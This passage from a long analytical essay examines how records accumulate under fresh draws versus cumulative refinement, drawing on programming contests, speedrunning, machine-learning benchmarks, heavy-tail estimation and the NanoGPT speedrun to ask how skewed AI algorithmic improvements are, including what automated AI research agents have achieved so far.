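The model also explains the droughts. After 100 failed attempts to improve a part, there is an even chance that the next 100 will fail too, because the part is probably already very good. The share of attempts that are radical resets hardly affects these results, provided that some attempts are refinements.

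A simpler cumulative process is the random walk, in which each attempt changes the previous result by a random amount, for better or worse. *Universal Record Statistics of Random Walks and Lévy Flights* (2008) proves that N steps give about √(4N/π) records, however heavy-tailed the step sizes are, as long as steps up and down are equally likely.

| Process | Records grow as | Effect of going from 1,000 to 1,000,000 attempts |
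|---|---|---|
| Fresh draws | ln N | Twice as many |
| Random walk | √N | 32 times as many |
| Refinement part by part | N/ln N | 500 times as many |
| Constant chance of a record | N | 1,000 times as many |

The number of records in a random walk also lies between ln N and N, so the number of records alone doesn't distinguish Yin and Wang's model from a random walk. The distribution of waits between records in their data is evidence against the random walk, which produces even longer waits.

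The weakest assumption is that there are always more parts to improve. Suppose a system has only 100 parts and people spread their attempts evenly over them. A million attempts then give about 880 improvements, far more than the 14 or so from a million fresh draws, but each further tenfold increase in attempts adds only about 230. Unless somebody adds new parts, refinement eventually slows to the logarithmic pace of fresh draws.

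### What competitors gain from copying

The programming contests show refinement most clearly. *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests* (Miu, Gulley and colleagues, 2018) analysed the code from 19 week-long contests run between 1998 and 2012 by MathWorks, the company behind the programming language MATLAB. Participants could copy one another's entries. About 6 percent of entries took the lead, which is roughly 140 records in an average contest, compared with the eight that fresh draws would give.

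Among entries that took the lead, small changes to the previous leader ("tweaks") outnumbered jumps to quite different code ("leaps") by 16 to 1. But a successful leap improved the score 11 times as much as a tweak on average, so leaps accounted for about 6 percent of records and about 40 percent of the total improvement. Leaps also failed far more often. As everybody copied the leader, the variety of code in the contest shrank.

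If refinement drives record-setting, hiding the best solution should slow it down. The first six contests were open from the start, while the other 13 kept entries secret for the first two days. Yin and Wang found that open phases produced about 2.3 times as many records as closed phases of the same length. The difference appeared both between contests and within those that switched from closed to open.

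Copying may not fully explain this. According to Miu and colleagues, participants couldn't see even their own scores on the first day, and on the second day they saw only their rank. An open phase therefore gave people better feedback on their own work as well as access to everyone else's.

Theory also suggests that groups gain little from working in parallel if they don't share results. *Record Statistics for Multiple Random Walks* (Wergen, Majumdar and Schehr, 2012) studied many separate random walks and counted a record only when one walker passed the highest point any of them had reached. The formulas in *Exact record and order statistics of random walks via first-passage ideas* imply that a thousand walkers set fewer than five times as many records as one walker in the same number of steps. If the steps have a sufficiently heavy tail, the thousand walkers set only twice as many.

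In closed data-science contests, Yin and Wang compared the current record holder with the other participants. The holder's chance of setting another record stayed nearly constant, while the other participants' chances fell roughly as 1/n, where n is the number of attempts so far. Holders may also be better competitors, which would make having the best solution look more useful than it is. Yin and Wang apply the result to AI companies, where a laboratory that keeps its best model secret can continue refining it while its rivals must beat a model they can't see.

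AI agents seem to depend on copying too. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes about 10,000 training runs by two agents, Codex and Claude Code, which tried to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. They reached 2,930 steps when they could combine published methods, beating the human record of 2,990, but didn't improve on the starting point when they were limited to new ideas.

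### Do the steps get smaller?

Yin and Wang counted records without measuring their size. Erdil and Sevilla had earlier studied the size, starting with speedrunning, in which people compete to finish a video game as fast as possible. They used 1,731 world records in 25 categories, each with at least 50 records. If R_t is the time of record number t, the average improvement followed

$$\ln\frac{R_t}{R_{t+1}} \approx A\,t^{\beta}$$

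where A is a constant and β is negative, so the steps shrink. Whether they add up to a limited total depends on whether β is below −1. If it is, record times approach a floor above zero. Otherwise they keep falling towards zero, however slowly.

Erdil and Sevilla's machine-learning data contain 1,552 improvements on 435 benchmarks. For the 254 benchmarks with at least three improvements, they set aside the last improvement on each as a test and fitted the same kind of curve to the other 967. They measured error rates in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the error rate to the success rate. They round the benchmark exponent to −0.5 in their discussion.

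| Data | β | Size of step 100, compared with the first | Long-run limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning benchmarks | −0.57 | 7% | None |
| Speedruns, first 50 records | −0.93 | 1.4% | None |
| Speedruns, first 10 records | −1.30 | 0.25% | A floor |

Erdil and Sevilla concluded that speedruns may be near their limits but that machine-learning benchmarks were far from theirs. The last row is a reason for caution, because the first ten speedrun records suggest a floor that disappears when the first 50 are included. No benchmark had more than 13 improvements, so the benchmark estimate rests on series about as short as the misleading speedrun ones. The benchmark data also weren't enough to determine whether the improvements shrink as a power law or exponentially.

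Individual steps varied widely around the trend. The top of the model's 95 percent range for the next improvement is about 54 times the bottom. Epoch AI's *Power Laws in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, a summary of the study, reports that about one improvement in fifty is ten times the recent size. If improvements were exponentially distributed, only about one in a thousand would be at least ten times the median.

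### Benchmarks since then

The data on machine-learning benchmarks come from the website Papers with Code and end in November 2021. Yin and Wang's AI data came from the same site, so the two studies aren't independent evidence about AI. Coursera reports that the site shut down in July 2025, though its data remain available.

Many newer benchmarks no longer separate the best models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 language benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29. It measured saturation by comparing the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the measurement uncertainty. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 43 percent were saturated, compared with 55 percent of those more than five years old, but this difference could be due to chance.

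Their test readily classifies benchmarks as saturated. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, it treats one with 10,000 questions as if it had 100. If the top scores are near 90 percent, a gap of 2.5 points between the first and fifth scores counts as high saturation, although it is about six times the ordinary sampling error. A benchmark can also count as saturated when all the leading models do equally badly, and a new kind of model may set records on it again.

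So Erdil and Sevilla's description of benchmarks as far from saturation is no longer true of many benchmarks in use. They expected progress to slow as models approached the error that no model can remove, such as error from mislabelled questions, but saw no sign of a slowdown yet in their data.

### Why don't the gaps grow?

If attempts are fresh draws from the same distribution, made at a constant rate, the typical time between records grows by a factor of about e with each record. Erdil and Sevilla found gaps that stayed constant or at most grew slowly and linearly. They considered this decisive evidence against constant sampling, though they ran no statistical test. Record theory supports their conclusion, since fifty records would take roughly 10^21 draws, and the probability of getting fifty in a million draws is below one in a billion.

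One reply is that effort grew. The earlier *Analysis of world records in speedrunning* found that a record's place in the sequence predicted its time much better than its date did, as we would expect if effort varied over the years. But to set 50 records in ten years with fresh draws, players' cumulative attempts would have to grow about 150-fold every year, which no game could sustain for a decade. Growing effort is a better explanation for the machine-learning benchmarks, which average fewer than four improvements each.

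Jones's combinatorial model offers another possible explanation, because every new ingredient doubles the number of possible recipes. Fifty records would need only about 72 ingredients, and a popular game may well have that many tricks and shortcuts. Erdil and Sevilla object that a model loses most of its explanatory power if we can choose both the tail of the distribution and the rate of sampling.

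The programming contests give a more specific reason to doubt it. The average entry combined code from 49 original sources, but 90 percent of entries drew directly on five or fewer recent entries. People built complicated combinations by making small additions to a good one, without searching the huge number of alternatives. Miu, Gulley and colleagues found that progress in these contests came mainly from people who switched flexibly between copying and innovating (*Flexible learning, rather than inveterate innovation or copying, drives cumulative knowledge gain*, 2020).

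The NanoGPT speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible, shows a similar pattern in AI training. METR (2026) counted 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. Independent draws from a fixed distribution would need about 10^33 attempts to produce that many records. Each record started from the previous record's code and was about 4.6 percent faster on average. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists 16 changes from one period, none of which saved more than about four seconds.

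Much of the progress came from outside the speedrun. METR attributes a 6.7-fold speed-up to techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries, a 3-fold speed-up to adapted ideas, and only a 1.6-fold speed-up to ideas invented in the speedrun. One of the largest gains, 30 percent, came mostly from adopting a newly released library. A sudden jump on one leaderboard can therefore reflect progress that other people made gradually elsewhere.

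### Attempts that nobody logged

Speedrunners often submit only their personal bests, and this alone can make fresh draws look cumulative. Suppose ten players each make 1,000 independent attempts. Together they set about ten records, as the fresh-draw model predicts for 10,000 draws. But they submit only their personal bests, about 75 runs in total. An analyst who mistakes these for all the attempts would expect about five records but find about ten.

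Yin and Wang's data have a milder form of this problem, because scientists don't publish most of their failures and contestants can test ideas privately before submitting them. Hidden attempts could explain a modest excess of records, particularly in the domains with only a few dozen attempts per task. But they can't explain 140 records in a programming contest, because repeated draws would need about e^140 attempts to produce that many.

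It also matters who made the attempts, because a thousand submissions from one person adjusting the same program are very different from a thousand separate inventions. Neither study can fully separate these cases.

The sizes of improvements, unlike the number of records, also depend on the scale used to measure performance. If a benchmark's error falls from 10 percent to 5 and then to 2.5, the second step is half as large as the first in percentage points, but almost the same size in log-odds. An estimated β, and with it the threshold of −1, therefore depends on the researcher's choice of scale, and the scores seldom have a natural one.

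### Which results survive

The 1/N law still describes people who can't build on the record, as the closed contests show. In Yin and Wang's model, it also describes radical resets, which set only about ln N records. A ceiling on quality still limits how high the record can go. The winner's curse is probably worse when people refine the record, since many refinements are small compared with the noise in measuring them.

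Other results fail when people copy the leader. With independent draws, the gap between the best and the second best indicates the size of a typical record jump. But when entrants in a programming contest copy the leading entry, the top two may differ by a single tweak, even if earlier improvements were large.

The size of the field also matters much more under refinement than under fresh draws. Suppose a field has made 10,000 attempts and that this total grows by 10 percent a year. At that growth rate, fresh draws give one record every ten years, whatever the field's size. Refinement gives about 110 records a year in this field and about 200 in a field twice as large.

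The average record still adds as much progress as is made in the average wait between records, which is ten years with fresh draws and just over three days with refinement. Adding researchers therefore makes the average step smaller, measured in years of progress, even if the tail is heavy and no pool is running out.

But that average mostly reflects tweaks. In the model, radical resets are no more frequent in a larger field than in a smaller one growing at the same rate. The number of records doesn't limit the size of these resets, which depends on the tail of the distribution people draw them from.

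## How heavy is the tail of research results, and of AI improvements in particular?

So far we have assumed a value for alpha. Knowing its value for real research would help us tell whether a mature field can still double its best result. But alpha is hard to estimate, because only the largest results carry information about the tail, and there are never many of them.

### How to measure a tail

The most common method, the *Hill estimator*, relies on the fact that the logarithm of a Pareto draw is an exponential draw. Choose a threshold u, take the k results above it, and average the logarithms of their ratios to u:

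$$\frac{1}{\hat\alpha} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln\frac{x_i}{u}$$

Suppose five changes to a training method give speed-ups above 2 percent: 2.2, 2.5, 3, 4 and 10 percent. Dividing each by 2 percent and averaging the natural logarithms gives 0.61, so the estimate of alpha is 1.7. Without the 10 percent result, it would be 2.8. The standard error is roughly alpha/√k, where k is the number of results, or 0.7 for all five.

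The Hill estimator takes for granted that the tail is a power law. A *generalized Pareto* fit doesn't. It assumes that a result above u exceeds it by more than y with probability

$$\left(1 + \frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

where σ sets the scale and ξ is again the shape parameter, 1/alpha for a power law and zero for an exponential tail. The price of this generality is precision. With 30 results from a tail with alpha = 2, the estimate of ξ will be around 0.5 with a standard error of 0.27, so its 95 percent range runs from about −0.04 to 1.04. That includes an exponential tail at one end and a tail so heavy that its mean is infinite at the other.

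### Lognormal or Pareto?

The lognormal is the hardest distribution to tell from a power law. For a very large sample of lognormal draws whose logarithms have standard deviation 1, the Hill estimator gives 2.1 for the top 10 percent, 3.0 for the top 1 percent and 3.6 for the top 0.1 percent. For a true Pareto distribution, it would give the same number at every cutoff. But a sample of 300 results has only 30 in the top 10 percent and three in the top 1 percent, so the standard errors are 0.4 and 1.7, too large to detect the rise from 2.1 to 3.0.

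A sharper test takes the logarithm of each result's ratio to the threshold, for results above it, and compares the standard deviation of these logarithms with their mean. The two are equal for a Pareto tail, but for the top tenth of any lognormal the standard deviation is 13 percent smaller. With 30 results above the threshold, the sampling error is about 18 percent, so the test needs several hundred such results, or several thousand in all.

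The two distributions differ only where there are no data. Both rows below describe a result already in the top 10 percent.

| Chance of exceeding the threshold by a factor of | Pareto, alpha = 2.1 | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 130 | 1 in 590 |
| 100 | 1 in 17,000 | 1 in 50 million |

The estimated exponent of a power law can change with the threshold, as it does for pop music. Sornette and Zajdenweber, in *Economic returns of research*, report that the number of gold records per singer between 1958 and 1989 follows a power law with exponent 1. When they fitted only the hundred most successful performers, the exponent was 2.7. A lognormal distribution would also make the estimated exponent rise with the threshold.

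### When only successes are published

Suppose speed-ups follow the power law from the example of the hundred teams, with alpha = 2 and a minimum of 0.5 percent, and researchers publish only those above 5 percent. They then publish one attempt in a hundred, and the average published gain is 10 percent, although the average attempt gains 1 percent. The Hill estimate of alpha is still right, because the part of a Pareto distribution above any threshold is a Pareto distribution with the same alpha. But the literature omits the number of attempts, and without it nobody can say how often a large gain will come.

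A gradual filter is worse because it changes the tail exponent. If the chance of publishing a gain of size x rises as x^c, the published gains have exponent alpha − c instead of alpha. With alpha = 2 and c = 1/2, the published exponent is 1.5, which makes the tail of all gains look heavier than it is. The bias ends only for gains so large that researchers publish all of them. Publication also favours lucky measurements, which can by themselves produce a tail in the published scores.

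A list of records leaves out even more results, but if each attempt is a fresh draw, it is still enough to estimate the tail exponent alpha, because the logarithm of the ratio of each record to the last averages 1/alpha. If people instead refine the previous record, the ratios measure the size of refinements, and the tail of fresh ideas remains unknown.

*modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) gives an unusually candid account of the failures behind one record in the NanoGPT speedrun. Three students tried about two dozen ideas. About a third failed in the first test run, and most of the rest failed in repeated runs. Several new optimizers needed more training steps to warm up than the whole run contained. Training on short texts before long ones saved computation, but recompiling the program at each change of length took more time than the method saved. The public list of records shows only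 the one success, which cut the record from 81.8 to 81.2 seconds.

### Patents, drugs and films

Economists have tried to estimate the tail from the money that innovations earn. Sornette (2007), in *Nurturing Breakthroughs*, collects several results:

| What was measured | Tail |
|---|---|
| Value of new drugs (Grabowski and Vernon) | alpha about 2/3 |
| University patent royalties, drug profits and returns on technology start-ups (Scherer) | alpha below 1, but the fit bends at small returns |
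| About 800 high-value patents (Harhoff and Scherer) | Closest to lognormal; a power law for the whole sample is strongly rejected |

With an alpha below 1, one item can outweigh nearly everything else. If alpha is 2/3, the sum of all the values averages only three times the largest value, however many drugs there are. But this estimate of alpha comes from drugs grouped into tenths by value, which leaves very few points to fit. Sornette calls whether the extreme tail is really a power law a delicate statistical problem, which seems fair given that the evidence from 800 patents leans towards the lognormal.

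Sornette and Zajdenweber wanted to estimate the returns on research, but companies keep poor records of them. They used film revenues instead, arguing that films and research both depend on talent, hard work, investment and luck. In 1993 *Jurassic Park* earned 868 million dollars, the second-highest-earning film 349 million and the hundredth about 23 million. Over the years from 1977 to 1994, alpha was about 1.5, give or take 0.3. This estimate is precise, but it measures film revenues rather than returns on research. Cinemas, advertising and word of mouth can turn a small difference in a film's quality into a large difference in revenue, and they need not do the same for a training method.

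Money may exaggerate the tail for innovations too. Kortum reported estimates that put alpha above 10 for industrial productivity, which seems to contradict an alpha near 1 for value. The two are compatible if value rises steeply with quality. If value is the tenth power of quality, then

$$P(\text{value} > y) = P(\text{quality} > y^{1/10}) = y^{-\alpha/10}$$

and a quality exponent of 10 becomes a value exponent of 1. A drug that works slightly better than its rivals can take most of the market. So the skewed values of patents don't tell us how skewed the underlying technical improvements are, and for AI training the technical improvements are what we want to know about.

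A long quiet period is weak evidence about what a field can still produce. Sornette and Zajdenweber recall that before Bednorz and Müller found a ceramic that superconducts at 33 degrees above absolute zero, even renowned scientists thought a breakthrough was very unlikely. Later researchers raised this to 135 degrees.

### Which changes made language models more efficient?

In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues compared hundreds of published models and estimated that the computation needed to reach a given performance fell by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to divide this progress among individual discoveries by removing innovations one at a time from a small model and retraining it.

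The model had 3.6 million parameters and was a transformer, the design behind today's language models. Most of the changes mattered little:

| Change | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Normalizing signals before each layer instead of after it | 1.87-fold |
| AdamW optimizer instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67-fold |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44-fold |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU activation function | 1.17-fold |
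| Different learning-rate schedules | Less than 1.05-fold |

The gains also overlapped. Four changes that should together have given a factor of 3.55 gave only 1.33. Gundlach and colleagues also compared their modern transformer with an LSTM, the type of network that dominated language modelling before 2017. The full difference was 7.9-fold, while multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7-fold. All of these factors are far below 22,000.

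They found most of the missing progress by varying the amount of computation. In their fits, the part of the error that training can remove falls as C^(−0.093) for the modern transformer and as C^(−0.067) for the LSTM, where C is the computation used. If both must reach the same error,

$$C_{\text{LSTM}}^{-0.067} \propto C_{\text{trans}}^{-0.093} \quad \text{so} \quad \frac{C_{\text{LSTM}}}{C_{\text{trans}}} \propto C_{\text{trans}}^{\,0.39}$$

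Each tenfold increase in the transformer's computation therefore multiplies its advantage by about 2.4. The other change that depends on scale is a correction to the balance between model size and data. Guidance from 2020, known as Kaplan scaling, led to models that were too large for their data, and the Chinchilla study of 2022 corrected it. At the scale of 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the breakdown is:

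| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of total gain (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Everything that doesn't depend on scale | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | About 3,360-fold | 100% |

The shares are logarithmic because the gains multiply. One change accounts for almost three-quarters of the progress and two for 88 percent.

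These numbers are extrapolated far beyond the scaling experiments, in which the largest transformer had 29 million parameters. The models of 2023 used tens of thousands of times as much computation. If the difference between the two exponents were a quarter smaller or larger, the total would range from 485 to 35,860, even with the measured result at 10^16 operations held fixed. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the total in every version. A better-tuned LSTM might also scale better, since researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers and few have tried to do the same with LSTMs.

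Ho and colleagues had also looked for changes in the exponents and found them negligible. Their evidence came from published models, among which newer models tend to be larger, so it is hard to separate the effect of better algorithms from that of more computation. The controlled experiments are better suited to separating the two, although they cover a much smaller range of sizes.

Scale dependence makes it hard to put a number on a discovery. One example is a series of ever larger transformers that all use *mixture of experts*, a technique that runs only part of the network for each word. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by 63 percent a year, while their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of two. The models are the same in both comparisons, and the growth involves no new discovery.

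### Forty jumps in the NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun avoids this problem by fixing the scale. Competitors train a model with 124 million parameters to a set accuracy on eight graphics processors. The competition's public log, *Modded-NanoGPT*, has 41 entries from May 2024 to October 2025, in which the time falls from 45 minutes to 2.345. That makes 40 jumps, after leaving out two entries that only re-timed an old record under new conditions. These are the ten largest, calculated from the log:

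| Record | Main change | Gain in speed | Share of total gain (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Four changes to the architecture | 47% | 12.9% |
| 2 | Tuned learning rate, rotary embeddings | 43% | 12.1% |
| 12 | FlexAttention | 43% | 12.0% |
| 9 | New skip connections, momentum warmup, softcap | 32% | 9.2% |
| 3 | Muon optimizer | 26% | 7.8% |
| 6 | Muon's work spread over the processors | 16% | 5.0% |
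| 4 | Improvements to Muon | 12% | 3.7% |
| 15 | More value embeddings, faster code | 12% | 3.7% |
| 8 | Separate input and output embeddings | 11% | 3.5% |
| 7 | New version of PyTorch | 9% | 2.9% |

Ten more jumps gained between 3.8 and 8.3 percent, and the other 20 gained less than 3 percent each. The three largest jumps account for 37 percent of the total and the five largest for 54 percent. If the logarithmic gains were 40 draws from an exponential distribution, the five largest would make up about 37 percent of the total on average, so the tail looks heavier than exponential.

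But that appearance comes from mixing early and late records. The five largest jumps are all among the first eleven. The top five of the first 20 jumps make up 59 percent of the gain in that group, and the top five of the last 20 make up 54 percent. Twenty exponential draws would give 58 percent. Each half of the log therefore looks like a sample from an exponential distribution, but the average jump is about eleven times as large in the first half as in the second.

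The Hill estimator has the same problem with the combined list. Applied to the logarithmic gains, it gives an alpha of 0.8 for the top 20, 1.2 for the top ten and 3.5 for the top three, so the tail looks heavier when more gains are included.

The size of the jumps also depends on how changes are grouped. Record 5 combined padded embeddings, a new activation function, a new way of starting some weights at zero and a new normalization. If we divide the logarithmic gain of each of the five largest records equally among the changes named in it, the five largest single changes account for about 37 percent of the total, compared with 54 percent for the five largest records. An equal split is arbitrary, and one of the four changes in record 5 may have produced most of its gain. Grouping can also make a discovery look larger. Records 3, 4 and 6 all concern the Muon optimizer, and if they were counted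 as one innovation, it would be the largest item, with a 63 percent gain in speed.

Late records also combine several changes. Record 40, the largest improvement among the last 20 records, saved about 5.3 seconds. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* roughly estimates that about 2 seconds came from letting the model subtract the output of its early layers before predicting, and 1.5 seconds from resizing some small parameters.

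One could instead measure a jump by how long it would have taken at an earlier pace of progress. FlexAttention equaled about a month of progress at the average pace since the competition began. Record 25, which came from another PyTorch upgrade and gained only 2.4 percent, equaled three days at that average pace but six months at the pace of the four slow months from late January to the end of May 2025. Anyone claiming that an advance was a discontinuity needs to state which past period they are comparing it with.

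The steps haven't shrunk steadily since then. In January 2026, *New Record* (ClassicLarry, 2026) reported a speedup of 5.6 seconds, nearly all of it from an embedding for pairs of neighbouring words. Given the records before and after, that was at least 4 percent of the running time, which is larger than any of the last 20 steps in the previous log.

### What a small fixed task can show

The speedrun is good evidence about how people improve a given system. METR sorted its records by how original the idea was. Shallow and moderate contributions together produced a speedup of about 21x, out of a total of 31x. The deep ideas and the one breakthrough, Muon, multiplied that by only about 1.5, though developers later used Muon in much larger models. The size of a contribution in this contest is therefore weak evidence of how original it was or how useful it will be elsewhere.

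The contest can't reveal gains that appear only at larger scale, because the rules fix the size of the task. *measuring the dark energy of ai progress*, a follow-up essay by the team behind the study of LSTMs and transformers, found no speedrun change that clearly produces such a gain. It puts progress on models of this kind at about 1.6-fold a year, close to what the team's experiments imply for training runs of about 10^18 operations. Some gains shrink as models get larger. The October 2024 version of the speedrun code was between 3.4 and 3.8 times as fast as the original on the small model, but it cut the cost only 2.5-fold on a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

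Steps can also be small for a reason unrelated to the supply of ideas. djdumpling points out that a replacement component must beat something experts have tuned for months, while an added component only has to be better than nothing. The successful change was an addition of about 15 lines.

### What automated researchers have found so far

AI agents give better data on failures than people do, because programs can log every attempt. In *AutoScientists* (2026), teams of agents kept seven changes to a small language model after 93 experiments, while a single agent kept none after 100. One of the seven was a new measurement of the starting point's noise, not an improvement to the model. Even with no successes in 100 attempts, the single agent could still have a true success rate as high as 3 percent, about the rate in Karpathy's 700 experiments.

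Agents' gains resemble recent human ones. Record 32 in the speedrun log, from an agent built by the company Hiverge, gained 1.2 percent, almost exactly the average of the last 20 records. METR counted four records credited jointly to agents and people by early 2026, and rated none of them deep. It added that recent human records were not very different and that four cases are too few for a comparison. Wang (2026) reported in June that the company Recursive had used AI to cut the record from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds, a gain of 3.1 percent, which only one of the last 20 records in the log exceeded.

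Nobody has yet reported a large new idea from these systems. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, a 2026 study of such agents, found that they combined and transferred known techniques and proposed nothing as structurally new as the transformer. Prime Intellect later ran a contest in which the agents had no internet access. The best models did far better than the rest, but Prime Intellect found that their winning techniques all resembled methods in the literature.

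These searches were very unlikely to find an advance like the transformer, because they start from a well-tuned program, run experiments that last minutes, and keep only changes that help immediately. They would discard an idea that needs a larger model to show its value. Their small gains are therefore evidence about the tail of refinements, the population the agents were sampling.

### Why did one change dominate?

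Chance alone is a poor explanation for the transformer's share of past progress. If the breakdown by Gundlach and colleagues consisted of seven changes with exponentially distributed logarithmic gains, the largest would account for 72 percent or more of the total only about once in 300 tries. A heavier tail would make a share that large common, but so would two other factors, and there is evidence for both.

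The transformer's advantage grew after its invention as scale increased. At the smallest scale compared, the 7.9-fold advantage over the LSTM splits into a factor of about 5.9 from the original transformer and 1.33 from later components. When Gundlach and colleagues used individual training curves instead of fitted lines, these factors were about 2.2 and 2.7, so the original transformer may not have contributed more than the later components at that scale. By 2023, the transformer and the Chinchilla correction together gave a gain of about 1,300-fold.

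The 2017 transformer also combined several earlier ideas, including attention, which researchers had used for translation since 2014, residual connections from 2015 and layer normalization from 2016. If these three contributed equally to the factor of 5.9, each would be worth a factor of 1.8, about the same as the later change in where to normalize. Counting several ideas as one, together with the effect of scale, could make quite ordinary improvements produce the lopsided table.

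They probably don't explain everything. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer's advantage was 77-fold at the typical scale of 2017, and they cite other estimates of 20- to 60-fold. So a developer with a large computer could have gained a great deal without waiting for later growth. The parts may also be worth little separately, in which case the combination was the discovery and splitting it is a mistake.

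Compared with the speedrun data, the transformer also looks like it came from a different distribution. The first 20 jumps, measured as multipliers, correspond to a Pareto tail with an alpha of about 7. Under that tail, a 2.2-fold gain would occur once in about 300 records and a 5.9-fold gain once in about 500,000. Someone who had watched people refine one program for years would have had almost no warning of a change that size.

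*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that developers may have found methods that favour large scale because they were increasing their computing budgets. Had budgets stayed flat, they might have found more methods that help small models. If so, the past breakdown reflects where researchers looked as well as what there was to find. The paper also describes an extreme case in which better algorithms raise performance only as long as there is enough computation to use them. An enormous improvement of this kind would produce a modest gain at first, and the rest would come only as fast as hardware was added.

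The evidence therefore supports a skewed distribution of AI improvements, but no particular value of alpha. Estimating alpha better would require a log that includes failures and the results of testing each idea at several scales. Gundlach and colleagues warn that some methods may do worse than existing ones in small experiments but better in large ones. Such methods would be missing from every data set here if researchers tried them on a small model and discarded them.
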